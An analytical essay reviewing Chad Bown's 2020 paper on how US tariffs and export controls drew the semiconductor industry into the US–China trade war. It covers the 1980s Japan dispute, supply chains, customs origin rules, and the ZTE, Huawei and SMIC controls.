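# Chad Bown's history of how semiconductors entered the US–China trade war

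## The paper, its argument and the chip industry it describes

Semiconductors, or chips, are small pieces of silicon that process and store data in phones, computers, cars and weapons. In 2018 the United States and China began a trade war, and by the end of 2019 their new tariffs covered more than half of the trade between them. Chips were among the first Chinese goods on which the United States imposed tariffs. In *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020), the trade economist Chad P. Bown examines how this happened.

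Bown argues that US policymakers brought American chipmakers into the trade war with China, first with tariffs and then with export controls, over the industry's public objections. The industry's opposition was odd, because in the 1980s it had demanded a trade fight with Japan and got much of what it asked for. Bown spends more than half of the paper explaining what changed in between.

### The author and the versions

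Bown has been a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a Washington think tank, since 2016. Before that, according to Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026), he taught at Brandeis University, spent 2010–11 at the White House Council of Economic Advisers and worked at the World Bank. He took a year's leave from PIIE, starting in January 2024, to serve as chief economist of the State Department. Most of his research concerns trade law and trade disputes, so the paper is most detailed on who filed which petition under which statute.

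The paper grew out of Bown's keynote talk to a productivity forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The conference's draft agenda, the OECD's *Market Dynamics, Competition and the Role of Industrial Policy* (2020), lists him as speaking on 30 November 2020 in a webinar on global value chains, or production that crosses several borders. He had already sent a manuscript on 4 November to the *East Asian Economic Review*, a quarterly published by the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a think tank funded by the South Korean government.

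Three versions came out within two weeks. PIIE posted Working Paper 20-16 on 17 December. The next day the Commerce Department announced that it was adding SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and Bown revised the text slightly to reflect this. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists, issued Discussion Paper 15597 on 22 December, and the *East Asian Economic Review* published the journal article on 30 December. The texts are nearly the same, but in the introduction to the CEPR version Bown still writes that US officials are "reportedly" considering limits on Chinese chip manufacturers, while in the journal version he writes that they have imposed them. Only the journal version went through peer review, which was double-blind, meaning that the author and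 reviewers do not learn each other's names.

The paper is a narrative history that uses trade data. Bown draws on timelines of policy decisions, import and export statistics, industry estimates of market share and earlier scholarship, especially a 1996 study of the US–Japan dispute by the economist Douglas Irwin. He does not estimate causal effects. When he writes that one event led to another, he relies on the order of events and how coherent the account is. He is fairly open about this. He was writing in the middle of the conflict, thought it was too early to draw a full set of lessons, and ended with a list of questions.

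### The fight with Japan

American firms dominated chipmaking through the 1970s. Some, such as IBM and AT&T, made chips for their own computers and telephone equipment. Others, such as Intel and Micron, designed and manufactured chips to sell to other companies, and are now called integrated device manufacturers (IDMs). Intel and four other IDMs founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977, and it became the industry's main lobby. IBM, AT&T and other firms that made chips for themselves joined in 1982.

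US chip imports from Japan nearly doubled every year from 1981 to 1984. Bown, following Irwin, gives several reasons. Japan's consumer electronics makers needed large numbers of chips and made most of them in-house. Ten Japanese firms accounted for half of the country's chip purchases and four-fifths of its chip production, which left outsiders little room to sell. Those firms also had banks in their own business groups, so they could keep building factories through a slump when smaller American companies could not borrow. The Japanese government had organised joint research from 1976. High US interest rates also pushed up the dollar, which made Japanese goods cheaper in America.

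Chipmakers that cannot sell into a large market lose sales and also risk falling behind on cost, because they learn by producing. In a 1994 study of memory chips that Bown cites, Irwin and Peter Klenow found that unit costs fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled, so three doublings cut them roughly in half.

A first round of talks in 1982–83 produced little beyond tariff cuts on both sides, and the industry then fell into another slump. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs. Its main complaint was that American firms still held little more than 10 percent of the Japanese market, even though Japan had removed its quotas and lowered its tariffs. The SIA also accused Tokyo of encouraging dumping, the sale of goods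 abroad at unfairly low prices, in both the United States and third countries. Micron then filed an antidumping case over memory chips, three other American firms filed another, and the Reagan administration took the unusual step of opening a third on its own initiative.

The makers of chip factory equipment opposed the Section 301 petition because their customers were in Japan, the country Washington was about to punish. One official told the trade press that they had "'zero' orders from US semiconductor manufacturers". The episode is a small part of Bown's account, but the firms' dependence on sales to the targeted country anticipates his explanation of the later reversal.

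With antidumping duties looming, the two governments signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in July 1986. Japanese firms agreed to limit their sales to the United States, and the Japanese government promised to address dumping in other countries. In a vaguely worded secret side letter on market access, Tokyo acknowledged that the American industry expected to reach 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Tokyo did not promise that share, but Washington enforced it as a commitment. In April 1987, Washington put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. Bown calculates that the tariffs covered less than 0.4 percent of US goods imports from Japan. Washington tied $135 million to dumping in third countries and lifted that part by the end of the year. It kept the tariffs on the other $165 million, imposed over market access, until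 1991, when American firms were close to 20 percent of the Japanese market.

The agreement raised chip prices, which hurt American computer makers but helped some Japanese firms, who put the extra profit into research and new factories. Most American companies had by then left the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, so restricted Japanese supply led to a shortage, and South Korean firms moved in. Their share of US chip imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989. Taiwan came next. Its government put $100 million into a new company, TSMC, in 1987, and Taiwanese chip exports to the United States grew nearly fivefold between 1989 and 1997.

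It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused. Bown is right to say only that the shortage "arguably" sped up the newcomers' entry. Samsung had started making memory chips in 1983, three years before the agreement, with technology licensed from Micron. Bown also notes that the size of the Korean jump is uncertain because the United States changed its system for classifying imports between 1988 and 1989. The timing is consistent with higher prices encouraging entry, but state support and existing plans also played a part.

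American demands for protection continued for another fifteen years, though from fewer companies. Micron sought duties on chips from its former licensee Samsung and two other Korean firms in 1992, from Taiwanese firms in 1997 and 1998, and from Korean firms again in 2002. In Bown's timeline, Micron requested every new US antidumping or anti-subsidy case on chips from 1992 onward. Bown writes that American firms used trade law aggressively until the mid-2000s, which is true, but by the end it was largely Micron, a memory maker, that did so. In a later survey, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (2024), Bown and the China analyst Dan Wang explain that price competition is harshest in memory because one firm's chips can largely replace another's.

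### How a chip gets made, and by whom

While Micron was filing cases, the rest of the industry was splitting into specialists. A modern processor usually starts at a fabless firm, which designs and sells chips but owns no factory. Its engineers often build on a basic blueprint licensed from the British firm Arm, and they lay out the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software. The design then goes to a foundry, which manufactures chips under contract. Machines there repeatedly deposit thin layers of material on a silicon disc called a wafer, project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive chemical, etch the pattern into the layers and check the result. Another company, usually in Asia, cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages them. A device maker, very often in China, puts them into a phone or a computer. Integrated device manufacturers (IDMs) such as Intel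 and Samsung still design and manufacture chips themselves, but they buy much the same software and machines.

The table lists the main firms at each step, with the shares that Bown reports, mostly for 2018 to 2020.

| Step or input | US-based firms | Firms based elsewhere | Share or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics | | The three US-based firms: about 85% of the world market |
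| Fabless design | Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia | MediaTek (Taiwan), HiSilicon (China) | US firms: 65% of fabless sales |
| Chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | The three US firms: over 40%; the other two: about a third |
| Chemicals and materials | Dow, DuPont | Shin-Etsu, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | No reliable shares |
| Manufacturing | Intel, Micron, Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries | TSMC, UMC (Taiwan), Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea), SMIC (China) | Factories in the United States: under 15% of world capacity |
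| Assembly, testing, packaging | Amkor | ASE (Taiwan), JCET (China), UTAC (Singapore) | About 6% of industry revenue |

The market for chipmaking equipment is more concentrated for particular kinds of machine than it is overall. For each of four kinds, one supplier has more than half of the world market. ASML has 75 percent of the market for lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Its machines can cost over $120 million each.

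Some of these numbers come with caveats. Bown counts Mentor Graphics as American because its headquarters stayed in Oregon, although the German company Siemens bought it in 2017. Bown and Wang list it as German under its new name, Siemens EDA. The design software and capacity figures both come from a 2020 report on government incentives for American chip factories, which the Boston Consulting Group wrote with the SIA. Bown and Wang write that the SIA "is certainly not a dispassionate observer". They use the same report as their source for the fall in the US share of manufacturing capacity from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020.

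American companies stayed in the business despite that decline. Six of the world's ten largest chip firms by revenue were American in both 1980 and the first half of 2020, though only Intel and Texas Instruments made both lists. Three of the 2020 six (Broadcom, Qualcomm and Nvidia) were fabless. The American firms that manufactured chips had more than half of their wafer capacity abroad. Bown argues that under these conditions, an "American" chip came to mean one whose intellectual property an American company owned, regardless of who made it or where.

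Cost was one reason chip design split from manufacturing. By 2020 a new plant cost more than $10 billion, which a foundry can spread over many customers. International rules also helped. A 1995 World Trade Organization agreement set a minimum standard of protection for patents and trade secrets, so a design firm could give its plans to a foundry with less fear that they would be stolen. A 1997 agreement on information technology cut tariffs on chips and related products, and China and Taiwan joined it a few years later.

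### Why the industry stopped asking for protection

Chip buyers had also moved. Between 1995 and 2019, the US share of world chip imports fell from 27 to 5 percent, the European Union's from 15 to 6 percent and Japan's from 8 to 3 percent, while China's rose from 1 to 23 percent. American imports had stagnated while China's surged because China had become the world's main assembler of electronics. Bown quotes estimates that it made 90 percent of smartphones and about two-thirds of personal computers and smart televisions.

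Trade figures overstate chip sales because a chip may cross one border as a wafer and another after packaging. In 2019, world trade in chips was $687 billion, while sales were $412 billion. Estimates of Chinese demand vary. Bown cites a count by the accounting firm PwC in which China was already buying more than half of the world's chips by 2012. Bown and Wang, using SIA data on purchases by electronics makers, put its share at 34 percent in 2020.

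This made China a customer that American firms could not easily replace. More than a third of the US industry's revenue came from sales to companies in China, and more than a fifth from Chinese device makers alone. Bown and Wang calculate from company reports that China accounted for about 30 percent of chip sales at Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia, and for half or more at Qualcomm and Texas Instruments.

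Bown argues that the chip industry now wants open borders because of how its chips are made and where they are sold. In 1985 a tariff on a Japanese chip hit a Japanese company and gave an American rival some relief. If Qualcomm designs a chip with Synopsys software and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on machines from Applied Materials, a US tariff on it falls partly on the three American companies involved. The tariff also protects very little, because the US market is a small part of world demand, and it invites retaliation in markets that matter more. Bown ties this to a more general finding from his work with Emily Blanchard and Robert Johnson on how value chains shape trade policy. It appeared as a working paper in 2016 and, according to Bown's list of publications, came out in the *Review of Economic Studies* in January 2026.

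The SIA's membership changed with the industry. By 2020 it represented fabless firms as well as IDMs, had the support of equipment and design software companies, and had admitted foreign members such as TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, against which it would have been strange to seek duties. It had no members headquartered in China. The US government opened a new Section 301 case in 2017, this time against China, without an industry petition. The SIA shared many of Washington's complaints about Chinese subsidies and technology theft, but it opposed the tariffs that followed and, later, the export controls on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

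This explanation is persuasive up to a point, and the equipment makers of 1985 are good evidence for it, since they were already behaving as the whole industry later would. But another explanation fits the same facts. Japan in the 1980s was beating American firms in memory chips, one of their main products, while the chips China exported in 2018 were, by Bown's account, at least a generation or two behind the frontier. American chipmakers may have declined protection partly because they did not yet need it, whatever their supply chains looked like. A history of two episodes cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would be whether Micron or any other American chipmaker asked for tariffs again if Chinese firms became strong enough to take sales from American firms in their own products.

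## Tariffs, purchase commitments and investment screening

On 18 August 2017, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into how China obtains foreign technology. The investigation led to a 25 percent tariff on Chinese chips within about a year.

### The complaints against China

In August 2018, USTR summarised its case in four findings. China used joint-venture rules, limits on foreign ownership and licensing procedures to press American companies into handing over technology. It kept those companies from getting market terms when they licensed technology to Chinese firms. It directed and assisted the purchase of American companies to acquire their know-how, and it supported hacking into corporate computer networks to steal commercial secrets. Bown describes the joint-venture rules as a trade in which a foreign firm got access to the Chinese market and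 its local partner got the technology, cheaply or by compulsion.

Chipmakers had their own complaints about intellectual property theft. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 for stealing trade secrets and infringing patents, and after a second round of litigation it received $175 million and a tenth of SMIC's shares in 2009. In 2018 Micron accused the Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC of taking secrets from Micron's plant in Taiwan. The two firms later brought accusations in China that Micron had infringed their patents.

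Bown also counts subsidies among the complaints, although they are not one of the four findings. Chinese plans from 2014 and 2015 aimed to raise the share of chips used in China that were made there. He cites an OECD study covering 2014 to 2018, which found that major Chinese chipmakers got most of their help from state investment that accepted lower returns than a private owner would. This kind of help is much harder to see than a cash grant. Bown thought it an open question how much these subsidies hurt other countries. In an earlier dispute, in 2004, the United States brought the first World Trade Organization case ever filed against China, over tax refunds that favoured chips made there, and China dropped the refunds the following year.

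### Which chips, and when

Bown dates the chip tariff to July 2018. USTR's lists show that this is right only for a minority of chips.

In April 2018 USTR proposed a 25 percent duty on 1,333 categories of Chinese goods worth about $50 billion a year. In June, according to its *Notice of Action and Request for Public Comment* (2018), it cut the list to 818 categories worth $34 billion and proposed 284 new ones worth $16 billion to restore the total. The list that took effect on 6 July covers transistors, light-emitting diodes and other discrete devices, which each do one simple job, but no integrated circuits. USTR's *Notice of Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2018) extended the tariff to all integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips, from 23 August, along with ordinary diodes and the machines that make chips. By Bown's figures, integrated circuits made up 81 percent of world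 chip sales in 2019, so August is a better date than July for when semiconductors entered the trade war.

The dating mistake does not weaken Bown's argument, and the correct date somewhat strengthens it. Between June and August, USTR received more than 700 written submissions on the second list and heard 82 witnesses over two days. It then removed five of the 284 categories but kept integrated circuits on the list, after the chip industry had argued at length against taxing them.

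China retaliated selectively. Its first list had 545 items worth $34 billion, including farm goods, cars and seafood, according to the US-China Business Council's translation, *List of Chinese Retaliatory Tariffs on the United States* (2018). It took effect on the same day as the American list. By the end of 2019 China had put tariffs on nearly $100 billion of American exports, while the United States had put tariffs on more than $350 billion of Chinese goods. China never put tariffs on integrated circuits or chipmaking equipment. It did tax discrete devices, but these were only a tenth of American chip exports to China in 2017. Bown calls the omission deliberate. The likely motive was that Chinese factories put imported chips into the phones and computers they sold abroad, and Chinese chipmakers could not expand without foreign machines.

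### Why the industry objected

In its March 2018 *SIA Statement on Trump Administration Section 301 Action on China*, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) shared the administration's concerns about threats to American intellectual property. However, it disagreed with the administration's remedy.

In comments filed that July, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) argued that a tariff on Chinese chips would barely affect Chinese companies, because they "export almost no semiconductors to the U.S. market". It wrote that most chips imported from China came from American firms, which had designed or manufactured them in the United States and sent them to China for packaging, the step that adds the least value. The United States also had a surplus of about $2 billion in its chip trade with China in 2017. The association's president, John Neuffer, told Congress that the United States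 exported $5.9 billion of chips directly to China that year. If the two figures count the same goods, imports were around $4 billion and a 25 percent duty would raise at most $1 billion a year, too little to put much pressure on the Chinese government.

The equipment makers agreed with their customers this time. Their association, SEMI, warned that the tariffs would raise prices and put skilled jobs at risk because they covered tools and parts needed for American chip production. Meanwhile, the administration had proposed tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese goods. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Proposed Modification of Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2018), comments filed in September, objected to duties on raw materials and circuit boards at one end of the supply chain and on servers and network equipment at the other.

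### What an American chip owed at the border

A hypothetical example illustrates the SIA's complaint. A company makes a $10 chip in Texas, sends it to China for packaging and brings it back. Under a 25 percent tariff, it owes $2.50. Packaging accounts for only about 6 percent of the industry's revenue, so if this chip is typical, the work done in China is worth about 60 cents.

The sum is right only if American customs officers treat the chip as Chinese. They assign a product to the last country where it became a new article with a different name, character or use. In 2018 the precedents supported treating the chip as Chinese. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1998) had ruled that chips assembled in Asia from American-made wafers came from the country of assembly. It relied on the reasoning in a 1980 decision that a bare chip was of no use until it was wired and sealed.

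The company would pay at most $2.50. A separate provision lets importers deduct the value of American parts assembled abroad, and the August 2018 notice preserved that deduction for the new duty. Wafers qualify because the customs agency, in *Request for Internal Advice* (1995), treated cutting up a finished wafer and wiring the pieces as assembly. With the right paperwork, the company would owe 25 percent of the remaining 60 cents, or 15 cents.

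The agency has also since changed which country it treats as the chip's origin. In May 2020 it ruled that transistors from wafers processed in Italy and packaged in China were Italian, because they already worked when they left Italy. *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) explained that the agency was applying its old principle, that a circuit originates where it becomes functional, to newer technology. In April 2025, *The country of origin of radio frequency (RF) front-end-modules* (2025) addressed almost exactly the invented case, in which the foundry GlobalFoundries made chips in the United States and had them packaged in China. The agency ruled that the chips were American and exempt from Section 301 duty. Such rulings apply only to the facts presented, but on similar facts the Texas chip would also be exempt.

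| The $10 chip, packaged in China | Origin | Duty at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| American wafer, older rule, no deduction | China | $2.50 |
| American wafer, older rule, with deduction | China | $0.15 |
| Taiwanese wafer, older rule | China | $2.50 |
| American or Taiwanese wafer, reasoning of the rulings since 2020 | United States or Taiwan | None |

Customs law therefore offered relief from the tariff for chips made in America, even though they sound like the SIA's best case. A chip that Qualcomm designed and TSMC manufactured had no American wafer to deduct, so under the older rule it was subject to the full tariff. This supports Bown's point that an American company's chip need not count as American under a tariff schedule.

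### The promise to buy more

The Phase One agreement, which took effect in February 2020, left both sides' tariffs in place and committed China to increase its purchases of American goods and services by a total of $200 billion above 2017 levels over 2020 and 2021. Bown saw a similarity to the 1986 agreement with Japan, since in both cases Washington asked for sales rather than a change in the rules.

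The list of covered products included chips and chipmaking equipment, but the governments did not publish a target for them. Bown estimated one by giving the sector the same share of the total target as it had of covered American exports in 2017, then spread the annual figure evenly over the months. Through October 2020, China's purchases of chips and equipment had reached a higher share of this estimated target than its purchases of the other covered goods had of theirs.

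Bown did not credit the agreement for China's chip purchases. Washington was already restricting sales to Huawei, and from September the press reported that SMIC might be next, so Chinese firms had good reason to buy while they could. Stockpiling is a plausible explanation, but Bown's monthly totals cannot confirm it because they do not show who bought the chips or whether they were stored. The pandemic was also raising demand for computers. Bown also acknowledges that he devised the target he uses as a benchmark.

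One part of the Trump administration was demanding that China buy more American chips and equipment while another was limiting sales of the same products to the large Chinese firms most likely to want them. Bown thought this contradiction "seemed unsustainable". China didn't have to buy a set number of chips, so it could have met its overall commitment by buying other things. But every restricted sale made the total harder to reach and gave Beijing an excuse for missing it.

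In his final count, which PIIE published in 2022, Bown found that China had bought none of the additional $200 billion it had promised to buy. Its purchases came to less than 60 percent of the full commitment and did not return to their level before the trade war. Strong early purchases of chips made little difference to the total.

### Blocked mergers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) offered a separate remedy for USTR's complaint about acquisitions. This group of government agencies reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can stop those that threaten national security. The prospect of a review alone sometimes deters buyers. Chinese bids for chip companies had faced this scrutiny well before the trade war, including state-backed Tsinghua Unigroup's 2015 approach to Micron, reportedly worth $23 billion. In 2018 Congress strengthened the committee's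 powers with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act.

In the best-known case of that year, President Trump blocked a takeover of Qualcomm on national security grounds, although the buyer, Broadcom, was then based in Singapore, not China. Shortly afterwards, Qualcomm's plan to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, failed because China's antitrust authorities would not approve it. The deal needed their approval because both companies operated in China. Bown notes the order of events but sensibly does not call China's decision retaliation, since he has no evidence of the motive. The episode does show that China could hurt an American chip company without putting a tariff on chips.

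### Chip tariffs after 2020

Bown writes that "1980s-style tariffs had become mostly ineffective" and that Washington turned to export controls for this reason. His argument rests mainly on the small American share of world chip imports. American demand for chips is larger than that share suggests, but most of the chips arrive inside phones and computers, where a duty on chips does not apply. By the end of 2020, he saw little sign that China had changed the practices that prompted the US trade case.

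Washington kept the tariffs anyway, and the Biden administration doubled the rate on Chinese chips to 50 percent from 1 January 2025. In December 2025 USTR finished a second Section 301 case, on chips alone, and found China's pursuit of dominance in the industry unreasonable. It set the additional duty at zero until June 2027. In January 2026 President Trump used a national security law to put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips from any country, with exemptions for American data centres and several other domestic uses. He left open the possibility of a broader tariff later.

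Bown's view of US leverage over China has held up well. After seven years of duties, USTR still saw a need for a second case, and that case's initial tariff rate of zero does not suggest much confidence in tariffs. The 2026 tariff is partly meant to get companies to build factories in the United States. It puts pressure on TSMC and Samsung, which want American customers, and Bown's argument about China does not settle whether that pressure will succeed. The customs rulings have also made the older tariff better targeted than it was in 2018. If the wafer determines origin, the duty spares foreign chips that only pass through China for packaging and falls on chips whose wafers were made in Chinese factories.

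In December 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), still opposed to the Section 301 duties, asked USTR to restore exemptions for particular products. It argued that the 25 percent duties disrupted American supply chains and undermined President Biden's goal of expanding manufacturing at home. In 2018 it had written of chips designed or made in the United States and packaged in China, but now it wrote that most chips imported from China came from plants there that American companies owned and ran. The new customs rule may partly explain this change in description, since chips from those plants would still be subject to the duty if their wafers were made in China.

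## Export controls: from ZTE and Huawei to foreign chip factories

In April 2018, before any of the new tariffs on chips took effect, the Commerce Department banned the supply of American chips, software and technology to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. American chipmakers temporarily lost a large customer as a result. Bown covers the case in a footnote and one row of a table, and starts his account of export controls in 2019.

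### ZTE

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. It put ZTE on the Entity List on 8 March 2016 but eased the restrictions later that month with a temporary general licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016).

ZTE settled in March 2017 and admitted 380 violations, including shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea. Ninety-six of the violations involved efforts to mislead or obstruct investigators. The civil and criminal penalties came to about $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million. The bureau also suspended a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, on condition that the company commit no further violations.

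ZTE broke that condition by misleading the government about staff discipline. It said that it had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees for their part in the scheme. When the bureau asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid all but one of the employees concerned their 2016 bonuses. In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. The bureau was not persuaded, but the remark shows how heavily ZTE relied on American parts.

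Bown's table dates the ban on exports to ZTE to March 2018, a month too early. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* shows that the bureau proposed the ban on 13 March, which may explain the error, and imposed it on 15 April. Bown's working paper *Export Controls* (May 2020) had given the correct date. The ban was to last until March 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018).

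The ban on ZTE lasted three months. On 13 May, President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because "Too many jobs in China lost". ZTE agreed to a new settlement in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow.

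The ZTE case complicates Bown's sequence of tariffs first and export controls second, but does not overturn it, because the ban punished one company for particular offences rather than setting policy for an industry. Trump then intervened and turned the ban into a concession in trade talks. In *Export Controls*, Bown complained that the president had politicised decisions that officials normally make on legal grounds.

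The same paper sets out the theory behind Bown's later criticism of the Huawei controls. He accepts that when an export itself creates a security threat, restricting it can be the best policy, because it deals with the problem at its source. But the restriction works only if other countries that make the same product restrict it too. Western governments coordinated their controls through a joint committee during the Cold War and through a looser agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, afterwards. If a country acts alone, its companies lose the sale and the buyer gets the product elsewhere. Bown also warns that the threat of being cut off might push Beijing into a more aggressive industrial policy.

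### The case against Huawei

Huawei was a much bigger target than ZTE, with 2019 revenue about as large as Microsoft's. Phones and other consumer products brought in 54 percent of that revenue, and equipment for telecoms operators 35 percent. Bown reports that Huawei had 27.5 percent of the world market for 5G base stations, the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. Ericsson of Sweden had 30 percent and Nokia of Finland 24.5 percent. No American company was a major supplier, so the US government had none to support with subsidies or "Buy American" rules.

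Governments worried mainly that Chinese law could compel Huawei to hand over foreign data that passed through its networks, and that poorly engineered equipment could let in hackers with no ties to Beijing. A British oversight board reported in 2019 that Huawei's development practices were unsuited to managing security risks over the long term. The second worry is easier for outsiders to check because it depends on Huawei's engineering rather than Beijing's intentions.

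As legal grounds for the American action, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the authorities. Huawei denied the charges. The document did not list the security of 5G networks among its reasons. Bown calls the indictment a "legal hook" for the controls, which seems fair.

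The listing took effect on 16 May 2019 and covered Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including its chip designer, HiSilicon. Another 46 affiliates followed in August. Suppliers needed a licence to supply them with any item subject to American export rules, and the bureau would refuse applications by default. A temporary licence allowed some dealings to continue, partly because rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment.

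### Too broad and too narrow

Bown argues that the 2019 controls were potentially too broad because they covered chips for Huawei's phones as well as its base stations. If only the base stations were dangerous, American firms were losing phone business for no security benefit. He later raises a possible reply, that phone profits could have covered losses on network equipment, but leaves the question open.

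Bown treats the second problem as more important to policymakers. The controls were too narrow because Huawei could buy chips from other countries. Only 5 percent of China's chip imports came from the United States, and he concludes that American exporters had no market power. He also cites a July 2020 SIA report on the chips needed for a competitive 5G radio network. Of more than 50 critical components, the SIA found only three that might be hard to obtain outside the United States, and said alternatives to all three were already in use or under development.

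The 5 percent figure leaves out much of what American companies sell to China, because trade statistics record where a chip comes from. A Qualcomm chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese. The figure therefore greatly understates how far Chinese device makers depended on American companies. It is a better guide to what the 2019 controls could restrict. Bown describes the Entity List as making it illegal for Americans to supply a listed company without a licence, but the regulations attach the requirement to the item, so even a Taiwanese company needs a licence to supply Huawei with an American-made chip. An American company may not need one for a chip made in Taiwan.

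The SIA was lobbying against the controls, so it had an interest in finding that they would fail. It also identified HiSilicon as a main source of the alternatives, but HiSilicon owned no factories, and the foreign foundries that made its chips used American machines. The SIA's report supports Bown's view that the 2019 controls were weak, but it does not show that Huawei could manage without American technology.

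### One chip under three sets of rules

One chip's path shows the gap in the export controls. HiSilicon designs a phone processor with American software. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly on American machines, and ships it to Huawei in China.

Under the 2019 listing, TSMC needed a licence only if the chip was subject to American export rules. The chip was not made in the United States and did not pass through the country, so it could be covered only by the de minimis rule. That rule applies to a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, generally 25 percent for China. A $40 processor would have needed more than $10 of such content. American design software and machines do not count because they never become part of the chip, so a chip that could not be made without them might still contain no American content.

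The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) looks at how a product was made instead of what is in it. An older version already existed, but it covered mainly products controlled for national security reasons and certain military and space items, which left out ordinary phone processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) added a version for Huawei on 15 May 2020. A chip from a foreign factory now needed a licence if it met three conditions:

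- The factory used essential equipment that was itself a product of specified American technology or software.
- Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed the design.
- The supplier knew that the chip was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

The HiSilicon processor met all three conditions. The first was very broad, covering testing equipment and potentially machines built outside the United States if the builder had used American technology. The bureau later explained that it considered equipment of the specified types essential if it was used at any stage of production. No 25 percent threshold applied. A parallel provision covered chip designs that Huawei produced with American design software. Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei if they shipped by 14 September.

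The second condition left a large gap. Huawei could not get its own design made, but it could buy a finished chip from a company such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if TSMC made it on the same machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed the gap on 17 August by dropping the design condition. The control now also covered chips that a supplier knew would go into equipment Huawei made or bought, and any transaction in which Huawei took part as buyer, intermediary or user.

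| Chip supplied to Huawei | May 2019 | May 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| HiSilicon design, made by TSMC on US machines | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| MediaTek design, made by TSMC on US machines | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |
| Made without US technology, software or machines | No licence | No licence | No licence |

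The table assumes that the foreign-made chips contain too little American content for the de minimis rule to apply.

The bureau made the August change partly to be fair to American sellers. It wrote that the gap had created "an uneven playing field" for companies whose similar products were already subject to American rules. A commenter on the May rule had argued that, if the aim was to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, Washington should license American companies to sell Huawei ordinary chips that were available elsewhere. The bureau instead put foreign chips under the same restrictions. It also refused a trade association's request to exempt older technology, because it wanted to review every transaction.

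### The choice for TSMC and Samsung

The FDPR's text restricts chips made with American machines, though Bown writes that the rule limited foreign chipmakers' access to the machines themselves. TSMC could keep buying American equipment and using it for all its other customers, but it needed permission to supply Huawei. Ignoring the requirement would break American law, and ZTE's ban had shown how severe the punishment could be.

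As Bown rightly says, TSMC and Samsung then had to choose between giving up Huawei's orders and building production lines without American technology. Washington was counting on them to keep the American machines, a fairly safe assumption given how few other suppliers there were. The chipmakers' licence applications suggest that Washington was right. Sbeglia Nin, in *Qualcomm allowed to sell 4G chips to Huawei despite trade restrictions*, lists Samsung and SK Hynix among the companies that applied to keep supplying Huawei. The Chinese foundry SMIC also applied for Washington's permission to sell chips to Huawei, another Chinese company.

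The FDPR thus substituted for the cooperation between governments that Bown had called for in *Export Controls*. Washington did not need Taiwan or South Korea to adopt their own controls as long as their chipmakers complied with American ones. But this approach put American equipment makers' market position at risk.

Those companies feared that customers would replace American tools with ones outside the reach of US controls. In August 2020 their association, SEMI, reported that the May rule had already cost $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. That is much less than the price of one advanced lithography machine, so the objection rested mostly on what customers might do later. SEMI predicted that the August rule would make American technology look unreliable. This fear was reasonable in 2020, but there was little evidence for it yet.

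The industry also had reason to complain that the policy was unpredictable. In February 2020, the press reported that the administration was considering limits on equipment for foreign factories that made chips for China. Trump tweeted against "the always used National Security excuse" and said he wanted to make it easy to do business with the United States. Bown recounts that the Semiconductor Industry Association applauded him, but three months later the administration issued the first foreign direct product rule for Huawei.

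### SMIC

The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), it cited China's policy of combining military and civilian technology and evidence of dealings between SMIC and parts of the Chinese military industry, reasons unrelated to Huawei's base stations.

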